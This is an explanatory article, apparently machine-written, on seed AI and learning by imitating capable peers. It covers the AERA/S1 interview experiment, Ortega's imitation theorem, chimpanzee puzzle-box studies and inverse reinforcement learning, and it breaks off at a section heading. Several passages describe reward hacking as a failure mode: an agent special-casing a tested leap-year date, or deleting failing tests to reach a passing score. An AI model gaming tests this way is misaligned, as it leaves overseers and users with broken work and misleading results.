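# Emulative learning for a seed AI: acquiring capabilities by copying capable peers, and where copying stops

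## What a seed AI is and what it means to learn by watching

A seed AI starts with modest abilities and is designed to improve them until they far exceed what its builders put in. In 1950, before the term existed, Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, which he guessed would take about as much work as educating a human child. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good added that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build one better than itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces research on self-improving programs back to Turing, Good and their contemporaries.

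The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re: AI* (1999), that he had invented it. His follow-up, *Re: seed AI* (1999), put its first publication more than eight months earlier. He meant an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. Such a system redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new infrastructure. LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, still defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its own source code without human help.

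A few years later, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined a seed AI more formally as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He warned that self-improvement helps only once there is some intelligence to do the improving, so it is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". A young system could work only on small parts of itself, judging its changes against clear measures supplied by its programmers, who would do nearly all of the work. Yudkowsky expected people to build this early competence. Several later proposals would have the system acquire much of it by watching and copying agents that are already competent.

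### What there is to improve

Yudkowsky's chapter separates a system's acquired expertise, cognitive talents and computational subsystems, which are roughly what it knows, how it learns and thinks, and the code it runs on. A system improves its expertise when it finds out that a date function mishandles leap years, its talents when it finds a better way of choosing which examples to study, and its subsystems when it rewrites the program that stores its memories. Yudkowsky thought expertise takes the least intelligence to improve and computational subsystems the most.

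Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. His example of the weak kind is human culture, in which each discovery makes the next one easier and knowledge accumulates faster and faster, but the brains making the discoveries stay much the same. In the strong kind, the gains increase the intelligence of the system doing the improving. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that ordinary learning is weak self-improvement. Goertzel had pointed out that although the human brain's low-level learning machinery is fixed, people change their higher-level methods of learning, as a student does who finds out how to study. Yudkowsky counted this as weak self-improvement too. Still, a system's learning method is partly built in and partly learned, and the learned part is at least a candidate for copying from somebody else.

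Recursive self-improvement is the process in which a system also gets better at improving itself. Yampolskiy's phrase is that it "gets better at getting better". He contrasts this with a program that speeds up other programs and that someone then runs on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. That program has improved itself several times over without any recursive improvement in his sense. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, write one round of improvement in a form close to this:

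Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Fₖ)

Here X is the thing that changes in round k, F is the feedback on how well it works, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. X can be a single answer, the model, the tools and memory around the model, or the tasks it practises on. In most existing systems, the improver stays fixed. The process becomes recursive when the improver also changes. Liu and colleagues stress that a series of increasingly better systems doesn't establish recursion, since a fixed improver can also produce one.

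Researchers use "self-improvement" more loosely than the formula does. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), they apply it to models that revise their own answers, training on self-generated data, agents that rewrite their own code, and automated AI research. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sorts the possibilities by analogy with human evolution. Changes to code and hardware designs correspond to genes. Reusable products of thought, such as tools, proofs and training data, correspond to culture, and division of labour corresponds to cooperation. Cultural improvement can go a long way without changes to code or hardware designs. The report's example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by repeatedly training on the results of its own search, with no change to its design. Learning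 from what other agents do is also a form of cultural improvement. A seed AI could therefore improve a good deal by copying before it changed its own code, though by Yudkowsky's standard this would be weak self-improvement.

### An agent that watches a programmer

Suppose a calendar program crashes every 29 February, and a skilled programmer repairs it while a software agent watches. She reads the bug report, runs the failing test, searches for the function that computes dates, opens the file, changes one line and reruns the tests, which now pass.

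The *situation* is all the information available at a given moment: the bug report, the files opened so far, and the output of the last command. An *action* is one move, such as a search, an edit or a test run. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. When the error message names a date function, the programmer's policy gives a high probability to opening the file that contains that function and almost none to rewriting the login page. The recorded sequence of her situations and actions is a *demonstration*, and she is the *demonstrator*. Another AI agent could also be the demonstrator. A *peer* is an agent that works in the same environment as the learner and can serve as its demonstrator.

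A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome. For software repair, the natural choice is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open language models, was trained on code with this all-or-nothing reward.

The agent learns from the demonstration by adjusting its policy π to make the programmer's action more probable in each recorded situation. Formally, training maximises the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ) over all the recorded steps. This is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of learning from demonstrations. *Reinforcement learning* can work without the programmer. The agent attempts the repair itself, the tests score each attempt, and training raises the probability of the actions that led to high scores. The objective is to maximise the expected reward of the agent's own attempts.

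A model can learn from every step of a demonstration, whereas a score of 0 after two hundred actions doesn't show where it went wrong. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of training fairly small language models, gives some idea of how large the difference is in practice. One imitation run raised the share of correctly predicted tokens (words or pieces of words) from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 training steps, without problems. Verma's first reinforcement learning run earned a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps, because the model couldn't yet produce an attempt that scored differently from the others, so there was nothing to reinforce. When a search agent had the same problem, a few hundred good examples to imitate were enough for it to start learning.

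Rewards can also go wrong in ways that demonstrations don't. In another of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The calendar agent might learn to add a special case for the one date the test checks, which would get it a reward of 1 but leave the program broken for every other leap year.

Verma argues for using reward because imitation can teach whatever someone can demonstrate, but not what people can only judge. He adds that a model trained to imitate can at best equal its demonstrator. That is fair for a perfect copy of one programmer, but much less obvious for an agent that watches thousands of programmers with different strengths, and researchers dispute it. Reward has limits too. At the scale Verma tested, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points, but the share of problems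 the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three points. The model had become more reliable at things it could already do. An agent that learns from reward still has to happen to produce a good repair before training can reinforce it.

### Imitation and emulation

Psychologists distinguish *imitation*, which reproduces a demonstrator's actions, from *emulation*, which reproduces the result by whatever actions work. The child psychologist David Wood introduced "emulation" in this sense in 1988. In 1990, Michael Tomasello used it to explain how chimpanzees who watched a demonstrator learned that a tool could fetch food but didn't copy the demonstrator's movements.

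An agent that imitates the programmer searches for the same function, opens the same file and makes the same edit. An agent that emulates her notes that the calendar now handles 29 February, and may reach that result by replacing the hand-written date code with a call to a standard library. Both work equally well on this bug. If the next program is laid out quite differently, her exact steps may be useless, but the result is still worth achieving. Emulation is harder, though, because the learner has to find the actions for itself.

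It also has to decide what the result was. Psychologists distinguish an observer who reproduces a visible end state from one who attributes a goal to the demonstrator and pursues that goal. The distinction matters in software because an observer could reach the end state "no test fails" by deleting the tests, which would do nothing toward the goal of a working calendar.

Machine learning mostly doesn't use this vocabulary, and its term "imitation learning" covers both. For agents built on language models, it often means behavioural cloning, which *Aviary* (2024), a project that trains such agents on scientific tasks, describes as supervised training on recorded sessions of people or a stronger model. The term also includes inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour and then trains a policy to earn it. This only partly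 resembles emulating a goal. In the versions that Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues tested on language models in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training also pushes the learner towards the situations the demonstrator passed through, so it copies more of the route than a pure emulator would. *Emulative learning* is a convenient name for acquiring abilities by observing peers, whether the learner copies their actions, results or goals.

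### How a current language model learns

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and coding agents, are the largest existing case of learning by copying. Developers train them in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers gather this text from across the internet and filter it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model keeps learning to predict text, but from a much smaller, carefully chosen set of requests paired with good responses. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as bringing out and formatting abilities the model already has, more than adding new ones. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from human preferences or an automatic check, such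 as whether a program passes its tests.

The first two stages are imitation exactly as defined above. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, which makes the model a policy and everybody who wrote the training text a demonstrator. The pretraining objective in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a sum of log probabilities of each next token given the ones before it, is then the behavioural cloning objective in different notation. In this stage, however, the model imitates the writing of text, and most text is a finished product. A repaired calendar program on a public website contains the corrected line, but seldom the searches that led the programmer to it or the wrong guesses she made first.

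The stages can also repeat. Verma recounts how the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, began with a small set of examples, applied reinforcement learning, selected the best of the model's outputs as new examples to imitate, and then applied reinforcement learning again. In the third step, the model was imitating an earlier version of itself.

Recorded sessions of good programmers can clearly give a seed AI knowledge, and probably working habits too. It is less clear that they can give it a better way of learning, because they show what a skilled person does and rarely how she became skilled. Nobody can demonstrate a task that no existing agent can do. For such tasks, the feedback F in the formula has to come from somewhere other than a demonstrator. Genewein and colleagues think a lack of evaluation that keeps pace with the system is one of the most likely reasons for self-improvement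 to stall. Which parts of a seed AI's growth can come from copying, and which need another source of information?

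## Proposals to grow a seed AI by imitation

Before a system can copy another agent, it has to recognise what that agent did and find a corresponding action of its own. This takes almost no work for the software agent that watched a programmer repair a calendar, because it uses the same commands as the programmer. A robot that watches a person has to work out which movement of its own arm matches the movement of the person's arm.

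Training by reward doesn't reliably produce this ability. *The SocialAI School* (2023), which borrows its tests from developmental psychology, describes an experiment on whether reinforcement learning would give agents a general ability to imitate, so that they could watch somebody use an unfamiliar object and then use it themselves. None of the three agents managed this with a new object. Human infants get steadily better at learning by imitation between about 9 and 15 months of age.

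Emulation also requires some knowledge of causes. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) discusses experiments in which primates watched a demonstrator use a tool to get a reward out of a box. When the box was opaque and the primates couldn't see what the tool did inside, they copied every action they had seen. An observer that knows which actions matter can drop the others and reach the result in its own way.

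The word "emulative" comes from this animal research. Proposals to grow an AI by copying instead use the terms "learning by observation", "imitative reinforcement learning", "developmental bootstrapping" or "universal imitation". They also differ on what the system must contain at the start, from a few hand-written rules about hands and objects to a catalogue of every world that a computer program could generate. Only one of the proposals has a working system.

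### AERA and its seed

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, came out of an EU-funded project on machines that learn social skills by observation. Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues built it at Reykjavik University with partners in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Its first agent, S1, learned to conduct an interview by watching two people do so. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account of AERA. It uses the word "seed" for the small amount of code that the designers supply, and the word also appears in the title of the team's later paper, *Bounded seed-AGI* (2014). Thórisson told Muehlhauser, in *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, that the work counts as seed AI because a system that constructs itself can't grow without a seed.

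This is a looser sense of the term than Yudkowsky's. AERA grows by adding and deleting large numbers of small rules, which a fixed core program runs, rather than by studying and redesigning its own source code. The designers also barred it from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, so that it couldn't remove the constraints they had set. That is one reason they call its self-improvement "bounded".

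In an earlier report, *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) held that no system can learn well from scratch in anything as complex as the real world. They therefore wrote a seed by hand for each new domain, called the Masterplan. The Masterplan for their first prototype fills an annex of about twenty pages, roughly half of them on speech.

S1's seed contained a few basic commands, such as move hand, grab, release and point at, and some rules about what they do, such as how an object becomes attached to a hand that grabs it. The seed also fixed the categories in which S1 received its data, such as an object's type and colour, each person's role and the words spoken. It had a handful of goals, including pleasing the interviewer, which S1 counted as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question. For the harder of the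 two experiments, the team added rules that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, and the interviewee for speaking. The team supplied no grammar or list of permissible sentences.

### How S1 learned

Nivel and colleagues call S1's rules "models". Each rule links one kind of event to another that follows it within a certain time. S1 runs a rule forwards to make a prediction, such as that the cube will be attached to the hand once the command to grab it has gone out. It runs the rule backwards to turn a goal into a smaller one, so the goal of getting the cube into the hand becomes the goal of issuing the grab command. S1 makes a plan by chaining several of these backward steps.

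S1 learns only when something surprises it, either because a prediction fails or because it reaches a goal without having predicted that it would. Suppose that one person puts a cube on the table, the other says "thank you", and none of S1's rules had predicted this. In simplified form, learning then goes as follows:

1. S1 goes back over the events it has stored since it set the goal: the cube touching the table, perhaps a turn of the head and a few words.
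2. It discards the events that its existing rules already deal with.
3. It treats each remaining event as a possible cause of the "thank you". This is closer to guessing than to proof, and it rests on the assumption that causes come before their effects.
4. It replaces the particular cube, place and time with variables, and looks for linear equations that connect them, such as a fixed delay between the two events. If a variable is still unexplained, S1 takes an older event and builds a second rule that acts as a condition on the first.
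5. It puts the candidate rules to use, keeps track of how often each one predicts correctly, and deletes those that do badly.

A failed prediction sets off the same process, except that the new rule then describes circumstances in which the old one doesn't hold.

S1 therefore learns what leads to what and works out its own actions from its goals, rather than doing behavioural cloning. This is closer to emulation, but the programmers specified what the interviewer and interviewee wanted, so S1 didn't have to infer it, which is one of the harder parts of emulation.

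### Twenty hours of mock television

In both experiments, two people sat at separate screens and met as avatars across a virtual table. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and an off-the-shelf speech recogniser converted their speech into time-stamped words. S1 received the coordinates of labelled body parts, the recognised words, and data on pitch and pauses, so it did not have to interpret images or raw sound.

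The first experiment was a pilot with two blue cubes, a red cube, a red sphere and a blue sphere. The interviewer asked the interviewee to pick things up and put them somewhere else, and the interviewee obeyed without speaking. After about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns, S1 could play either part without error. It had learned to connect "there" with a pointing gesture, and "it" with the object that had just come up. It had also learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to move it, as well as by using its own hand.

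In the second experiment, the mock television interview, the participants discussed what the objects on the table were made of and how to recycle them. The objects were now an aluminium can, a glass bottle, a plastic bottle, a cardboard box, a newspaper and a wooden cube. The participants had no script, but they kept to a vocabulary of 100 words. S1 watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns. Nivel and colleagues attributed the longer time to the sentences, which could combine in far more ways than anything in the pilot.

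S1 could then conduct the whole interview in either role. It asked questions in a sensible order, answered suitably in grammatical sentences, took turns slightly more slowly than a human, and picked up an object while calling it "this". In the sessions it watched, S1 had seen the interviewer cut the interviewee short when time was running out, but had never seen an interviewee spend too long on the first questions. When S1 was the interviewer, the human interviewee deliberately did so, and S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted. A system that had only memorised when interruptions occur would probably have waited until near the end.

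To judge S1's success, the team inspected videos of its interviews for errors and found none. They also used t-pattern analysis, a statistical method that finds sequences of events recurring with similar time gaps between them. One arrangement of 49 events appeared with similar timing in all three conditions: two humans, S1 as interviewer and S1 as interviewee. The humans' behaviour contained somewhat more complex patterns than S1's. Nivel and colleagues explain that, in the pilot, S1 had formed simpler versions of what it saw that still achieved the same goals, as one would expect of an emulator.

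The count of zero errors is weaker evidence than it looks. Nivel and colleagues explain in their conference paper, *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, that they let S1 go on observing until it could perform either role without mistakes, so they had more or less waited for an error-free test. The videos they analysed covered only about 15 minutes of the second task. S1 watched two of its developers, whom OpenAERA's *AERA Demos* identifies as Kris and Eric, and one of them was also its partner in the tests. Nobody independent of the team seems to have judged its performance.

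The domain was also very narrow. The speech recogniser made so many mistakes that the team filtered its output through the list of 100 words, so S1 never encountered a word outside it. Every question and answer in the demonstrations was correct, and Nivel and colleagues concede that learning from faulty language would have taken S1 well over 20 hours. They argue that the results should carry over to other tasks because nothing in the architecture is specific to interviews. Project partners tried related ideas on the video games Pong and Sokoban, but with different architectures. S1 itself shows that a hand-written seed can learn to perform one small task competently.

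Whether it shows *recursive* self-improvement is more doubtful. In terms of Liu and colleagues' formula, S1's rules are what changes, and surprise is the feedback. The improver is the procedure that builds, tests and deletes the rules, and it stays fixed. Nivel and colleagues argue that the word still applies because better rules direct S1's attention to more relevant events, which improves its later learning. AERA can also form rules about its own operation and adjust it, but S1 didn't use this facility. Nivel and colleagues acknowledged that S1 could hardly learn about causes it couldn't observe, had no curiosity and couldn't run its own experiments, and that they had too little evidence to say whether the method would scale.

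AERA continued as a research project. Thórisson told Muehlhauser that it was a "proto-architecture", that adding curiosity had been surprisingly easy, and that work on analogy was under way. The code is now public on GitHub under the name OpenAERA. The project's media page includes a 2016 talk on growing self-improvers and press coverage up to 2022, but its only demonstrations of the system are still S1's interviews.

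### A reward for imitation

AERA's designers wrote goals into the seed that suited one kind of conversation. A forum post, *Imitative Reinforcement Learning as an AGI Approach*, suggests a much more general goal: reward agents for imitating each other, in addition to rewarding them for meeting basic needs. The post gives no formula, but the idea comes to something like this:

total reward = reward for basic needs + λ × reward for matching a peer

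Here λ sets how much imitation counts. The case for the second term is that a goal such as "acquire food" gives very little guidance towards complicated behaviour whose benefits come only much later. Babies, for example, start to talk years before they could know what language will do for them. According to the post, they do it because adults talk a lot and because talking back is rewarding in itself.

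Rewarding imitation is a sensible answer to a real problem. Verma's first reinforcement learning run stalled because its reward was out of reach, and a reward for imitation would have been easier to reach. But the agent still has to produce a matching action before it can earn that reward. If the learner can see exactly what its peer did, behavioural cloning is more direct. The post also doesn't explain how to measure a match, or how a group of equally ignorant agents would develop anything worth copying.

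The post also argues that humans and chimpanzees separated too recently for slightly better learning to explain the enormous gap between them. It concludes that the main difference must be that the human brain rewards imitation more strongly, through the chemical messenger dopamine. A commenter asked for a citation, and the post has none. Experiments in which chimpanzees copied a result but not the movements fit the idea that humans are more inclined to imitate, but they are not evidence about dopamine.

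When the post appeared, machines were far behind people at language. The post attributed this to people learning language by imitation while machines learned directly from their environment. Language models have since confirmed that copying is important, but they learned without any reward for imitation and without a community of agents.

They also needed far more material than a child does. GPT-3, an early large language model, trained on more than 200 billion tokens, about two thousand times what an average 12-year-old has encountered. A survey, *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), suggests that one reason may be that such training is emulation, not imitation as Tomasello defined it. If so, the social setting the post describes could still be useful because it makes learning more efficient. Nobody has shown that a reward for imitation would have that effect.

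### A child's order of learning

Mark Stefik and Robert Price, of the research laboratory PARC, think that imitation comes fairly late. Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, propose building AI systems with bodies that acquire abilities in roughly the order in which children do. They distinguish innate competences, which the designers have to supply, from those that a system develops by itself and those that it gets from other people. Their sequence runs:

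1. perceiving, understanding and handling objects
2. forming goals, taking several steps towards them and discovering abstractions
3. curiosity
4. imitation
5. imagination, coordination with others and play
6. communication and language

An example shows why imitation isn't at the top of the list. A toddler is building a tower of blocks while his father walks to a closet with an armful of presents. The father stops at the door and looks at him, and the boy runs over and opens it. To do this, the boy has to know that his father has a plan, needs a free hand to carry it out, and would have to drop the presents to free one. He also has to see that he could open the door himself. A system without this knowledge could copy the movement of opening a door, but it wouldn't know when doing so was useful.

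S1 started with much more built in than this sequence does. Its seed already divided the world into objects, hands and people with roles, and contained the consequences of grabbing. The motion sensors and the speech recogniser handled perception. Stefik and Price want a system to learn much of what Nivel and colleagues wrote in by hand.

That is much harder, and the results so far are modest. Stefik and Price acknowledge that developmental AI systems had not surpassed children younger than toddlers. Models of planning, curiosity and language acquisition exist, but researchers still have to adapt them to systems that learn through a body. The remaining gaps are nonverbal communication, speech, reading and writing. These gaps are serious barriers because learning would speed up just after a system closed them. People use these four abilities to acquire most of what others know, and a system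 without them has to find out nearly everything for itself.

Language models make this sequence look less necessary, because they read and write fluently without first learning to handle blocks. Stefik and Price reply that such models learn from text without its context, including where a statement came from and whether it is trustworthy. They add that the models don't update their picture of the world through interaction, apart from what fits into a conversation. As an example, Stefik and Price retell a story about an early captioning system that described a bronze statue as a man riding a horse down a street. That mistake dates from about 2015 and is weak evidence about today's models. The point about lasting learning from experience is stronger, because a seed AI that can't retain what it learns can't grow. But a system could fail to retain what it learns whatever order it learned things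 in, so the point doesn't establish that a seed AI must follow a child's path.

### Imitation as the definition of agency

The other proposals treat imitation as a way to acquire abilities, but Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, defines agency in terms of it. AI researchers usually define an agent as something that acts to maximise a reward. Ortega's agent instead continues the patterns it finds in its experience, and reward is just one more thing it may observe.

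In a version for general readers, Ortega gives the example of learning to cook with a chef. Sometimes the chef performs the next step, and sometimes he leaves it to the learner. She can't tell in advance which it will be, so she tries to predict the next step every time. She then either sees what the chef does or acts on her own prediction. The standard for her action is what the chef would have done in her place.

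Ortega's agent has the largest starting equipment of any of these proposals. It contains every computable rule by which a history of actions and observations could unfold, and it gives shorter programs more weight. Its prediction is the weighted sum

M(x) = Σₚ w(p) νₚ(x)

where νₚ(x) is the probability that program p gives to the history x, and w(p) is the program's weight, for example 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. As observations come in, programs that predicted them gain weight. The agent doesn't count its own actions as evidence, so it can't mistake its own choices for facts about the world. When its turn comes, it draws an action from its current prediction.

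Ortega proves that the agent's behaviour converges on the demonstrator's. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- One fixed, computable rule generates the world, and the demonstrator is part of that world.
- At each step that either side could supply, a coin flip decides who does. The coin's bias may depend on the history the agent has seen, but the flip must be independent of what the demonstrator would do next.
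- The agent can't tell beforehand whether the step will fall to it.
- The agent gets infinitely many turns. For a finite bound, its chance of getting the next turn must also stay below some limit short of certainty, so that demonstrations keep coming.

Let Dₜ be the gap between the demonstrator's probabilities and the agent's at the agent's turn t. (Ortega uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions agree.) Then the expected gaps, added up over an endless run, satisfy

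Σₜ E[Dₜ] ≤ r × C, with C = −ln w(p*)

where p* is the program that generates the true world and r is the largest value that the odds of the agent's getting the turn can take. If the demonstrator always has exactly one right action, the same bound applies to the expected number of times the agent does something else.

The proof relies on the true program being in the mixture with weight w(p*), so over a history of any length, the agent's predictions can be worse than the true program's by at most C in total. The agent observes the demonstrator's steps, so its errors in predicting them count toward that total. Because a coin flip decides who acts, the steps that fall to the agent are no harder on average than the ones it watches. The limit on its errors as an observer therefore also applies to its errors as an actor, multiplied by the odds that the agent acts.

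If 1,000 bits are enough to describe the world, C is about 693, and with a fair coin the expected number of wrong actions in an infinite run is at most 693. If the agent takes nine turns in ten, the limit is nine times as high. A real kitchen with a chef in it would take vastly more than 1,000 bits to describe, so the theorem guarantees that large errors eventually stop, but not that they stop within any useful time.

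The result is weaker than the word "universal" might suggest. The theorem defines an error as a departure from what the demonstrator would have done, so an agent that burns the sauce when the chef would have burned it has made no error. Ortega says that the theorem guarantees neither the highest reward nor safety. The theorem also fails to hold when the agent can tell that its turn has come, or when it watches easy cases and then has to act in hard ones. Most practical training breaks the assumptions in one of these ways. For example, a calendar agent that learns from recorded repairs and then works alone has no coin flip to keep the situations it learns from like the ones it acts in.

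The agent isn't computable either. Ortega points out that for any computable agent, someone could construct a computable world in which it fails. A real system can at most be guaranteed to learn worlds up to a certain complexity, such as those that a program of n bits can describe, and its own description must then grow roughly in proportion to n. A small seed AI therefore can't be guaranteed to learn every world much more complex than itself. It may still do well in the actual world, which is presumably easier to learn than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Ortega concludes, more hopefully, that an AI built on these lines has to keep growing to become more competent. He adds that claims of very broad competence may be true but impossible to prove.

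### Why not copy the software?

A commenter on *Imitative Reinforcement Learning as an AGI Approach* objected that imitation is mostly "just a way of downloading software from one human to another". The commenter argued that AI systems are already software, so they could copy each other directly instead of imitating.

This objection is right for two agents of the same design. Copying a file takes minutes, loses nothing and needs no demonstrations. S1 spent 20 hours learning to interview, but a second S1 would only have needed the first one's rules. The objection seriously weakens one part of the post, which recommends running many agents in parallel and having them learn from each other because it expects processors to get cheaper but not much faster. If one of those agents discovers something useful, the simplest way to spread it is to copy that agent. Imitation has an advantage only once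 the agents have learned different things, because replacing one with a copy of another loses what the replaced agent knew.

The objection is much weaker when the demonstrator is a person. Nobody can export a programmer's skill from her brain, so a machine has to learn it from what she does, writes or says. According to the post itself, computers have reason to imitate if they are to use what people already know instead of rediscovering it all.

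Some software is closed in much the same way. The companies behind many of the most capable AI models keep the parameters private and sell access to the outputs. An outsider can give such a model a task and record what it does, but can't copy the parameters that produce its behaviour.

Even an open system may be of no use to an agent built differently, since one program's internal parts seldom fit into another. *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images* (2014) describes a compromise. Each agent has a "software image", a description of itself that others can inspect. An apprentice uses these images to find an expert similar enough to itself, then learns by observing the expert's image. This gives the apprentice a better view of the expert than it would get from outside, but it works only if the expert has an image, which people and closed models don't.

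## Choosing whom to watch and what to copy

A seed AI that can't copy another agent's software has to learn from what that agent does. Its builder must decide what it should copy, such as the agent's actions, their results, or the goals behind them. The builder must also decide which agents it should watch, and when. Much of the evidence on both questions comes from animals and children.

### The puzzle box

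Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested whether the choice between imitation and emulation depends on what the observer can see. They built two plastic boxes that were identical except that one was transparent and the other opaque. A human demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and poked a stick into the hole beneath, where it hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front, pushed the stick into a second hole and pulled out some food. The steps at the top did not help free the food because the barrier blocked the stick, and observers could see this in the transparent box.

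The subjects were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at Scottish nurseries, who got a sticker instead of food. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
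| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless steps, then dropped them once they could see inside. Those that started with the transparent box kept skipping the steps with the opaque one, presumably because they remembered the barrier. With only six animals in each group, the percentages are rough, but the drop from 59% to 6% is hard to explain by chance. The chimpanzees weren't pure emulators, though, because they mostly opened the front door the way they had seen the demonstrator do it, by either lifting or sliding it.

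The children poked the stick into the top hole whichever box they had. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her, so in the main study she left the room during each attempt, but the children still copied her. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports the same habit in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment.

Horner and Whiten think the children may have taken the useless steps to be deliberate, since the adult repeated them several times and never treated them as a mistake. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes an earlier experiment that fits this explanation. Infants of 14 months who watched an adult switch on a light panel with her forehead copied this odd action only when she seemed to have chosen it. They used their foreheads when her hands were free, but pressed the panel with their hands when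 she was holding a cloth around herself and couldn't use hers.

Copying everything can therefore be sensible. Suppose the programmer who repairs the calendar always clears a cache before she runs the tests. This may be an old habit, or the tests may silently run the old code unless she does it. If the agent can't tell which from a recording and has no other way to find out, it should probably clear the cache too. If it can repeat the repair without that step and check the result, it can learn whether the step is needed, as the chimpanzee could with the transparent box.

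### Actions, situations and rewards

Machine learning has a method for each of the three things a learner might copy. For actions, it is behavioural cloning.

A learner can instead try to reach the same situations as the demonstrator, by whatever actions work. Let ρ_E(s) be the share of time that the demonstrator spends in situation s, and ρ_π(s) the share that the learner spends there under its policy π. Training then looks for the policy that makes

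D(ρ_π, ρ_E)

as small as possible, where D is some measure of the difference between two distributions. This is closer to emulation, but how close depends on which situations count. "The stick is in the top hole" is a situation too, so a learner that matches everything the demonstrator passed through will copy the useless steps. If it matches only the last situation, it will skip them, but it may also reach that situation in a way the demonstrator would have rejected, such as deleting a failing test.

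To copy goals, a learner needs *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998. In the simplest version, the learner looks for a reward R under which the demonstrator's policy π_E does at least as well as any other policy π:

J_R(π_E) ≥ J_R(π) for every π

Here J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. This method is attractive because a goal can carry over to a new task where the old actions and intermediate situations are useless. However, behaviour is surprisingly weak evidence of the goal behind it.

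### One repair, many rewards

Suppose the programmer could have repaired the date function, deleted the failing test or left the bug alone, and that she repaired the function. Four possible rewards would score her options like this:

| Possible reward | Repair the function | Delete the test | Leave the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the calendar works | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if no test fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |
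| 1 if the file with the date function has changed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row satisfies the inequality, because no other option scores higher than the one she took. The last row would fit any behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 when they published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning.

Infinitely many other rewards favour the same behaviour. Doubling a reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best. We can also assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s, with zero for the situation in which the session ends, and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole session, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. That amount is the same whatever she does, so the rewards for individual moves can change a lot without changing which behaviour is best.

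Such differences are harmless as long as they leave the best behaviour unchanged everywhere, but the differences between the first three rows change it. If the next bug is in the code that displays dates, an agent that has inferred the third reward will make a pointless change to the wrong file, and one that has inferred the second may delete the test.

More evidence helps, provided the learner assumes something about how the demonstrator chooses. A common assumption is that better actions are more likely but not certain:

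P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after action a, and β sets how reliably she picks the best action. With a large β, a programmer who cared only about passing tests would be indifferent between repairing the function and deleting the test, and would delete it about half the time. The chance that she would repair the function ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. For a programmer with a reward of zero, the chance is about 1 in 59,000. Ten repairs to the same file still can't distinguish the first reward from the third, but one repair to a different file can, so the variety of the demonstrations matters more here than their number.

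The assumption can also mislead the learner. If the programmer clears the cache out of habit, a learner that assumes she is choosing well will wrongly infer either that clearing it is necessary or that she likes it cleared. The learner is then in much the same position as the child with the puzzle box.

An agent with its own reward can avoid this problem, because it only needs to know whether following the demonstrator increases that reward, not what the demonstrator wants. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) simulates such agents. They search for rewards alongside an expert, without trying to infer its goals or its model of the environment, and then have to continue without it. The main question for such an agent is when copying is better than learning on its own.

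### The social learning tournament

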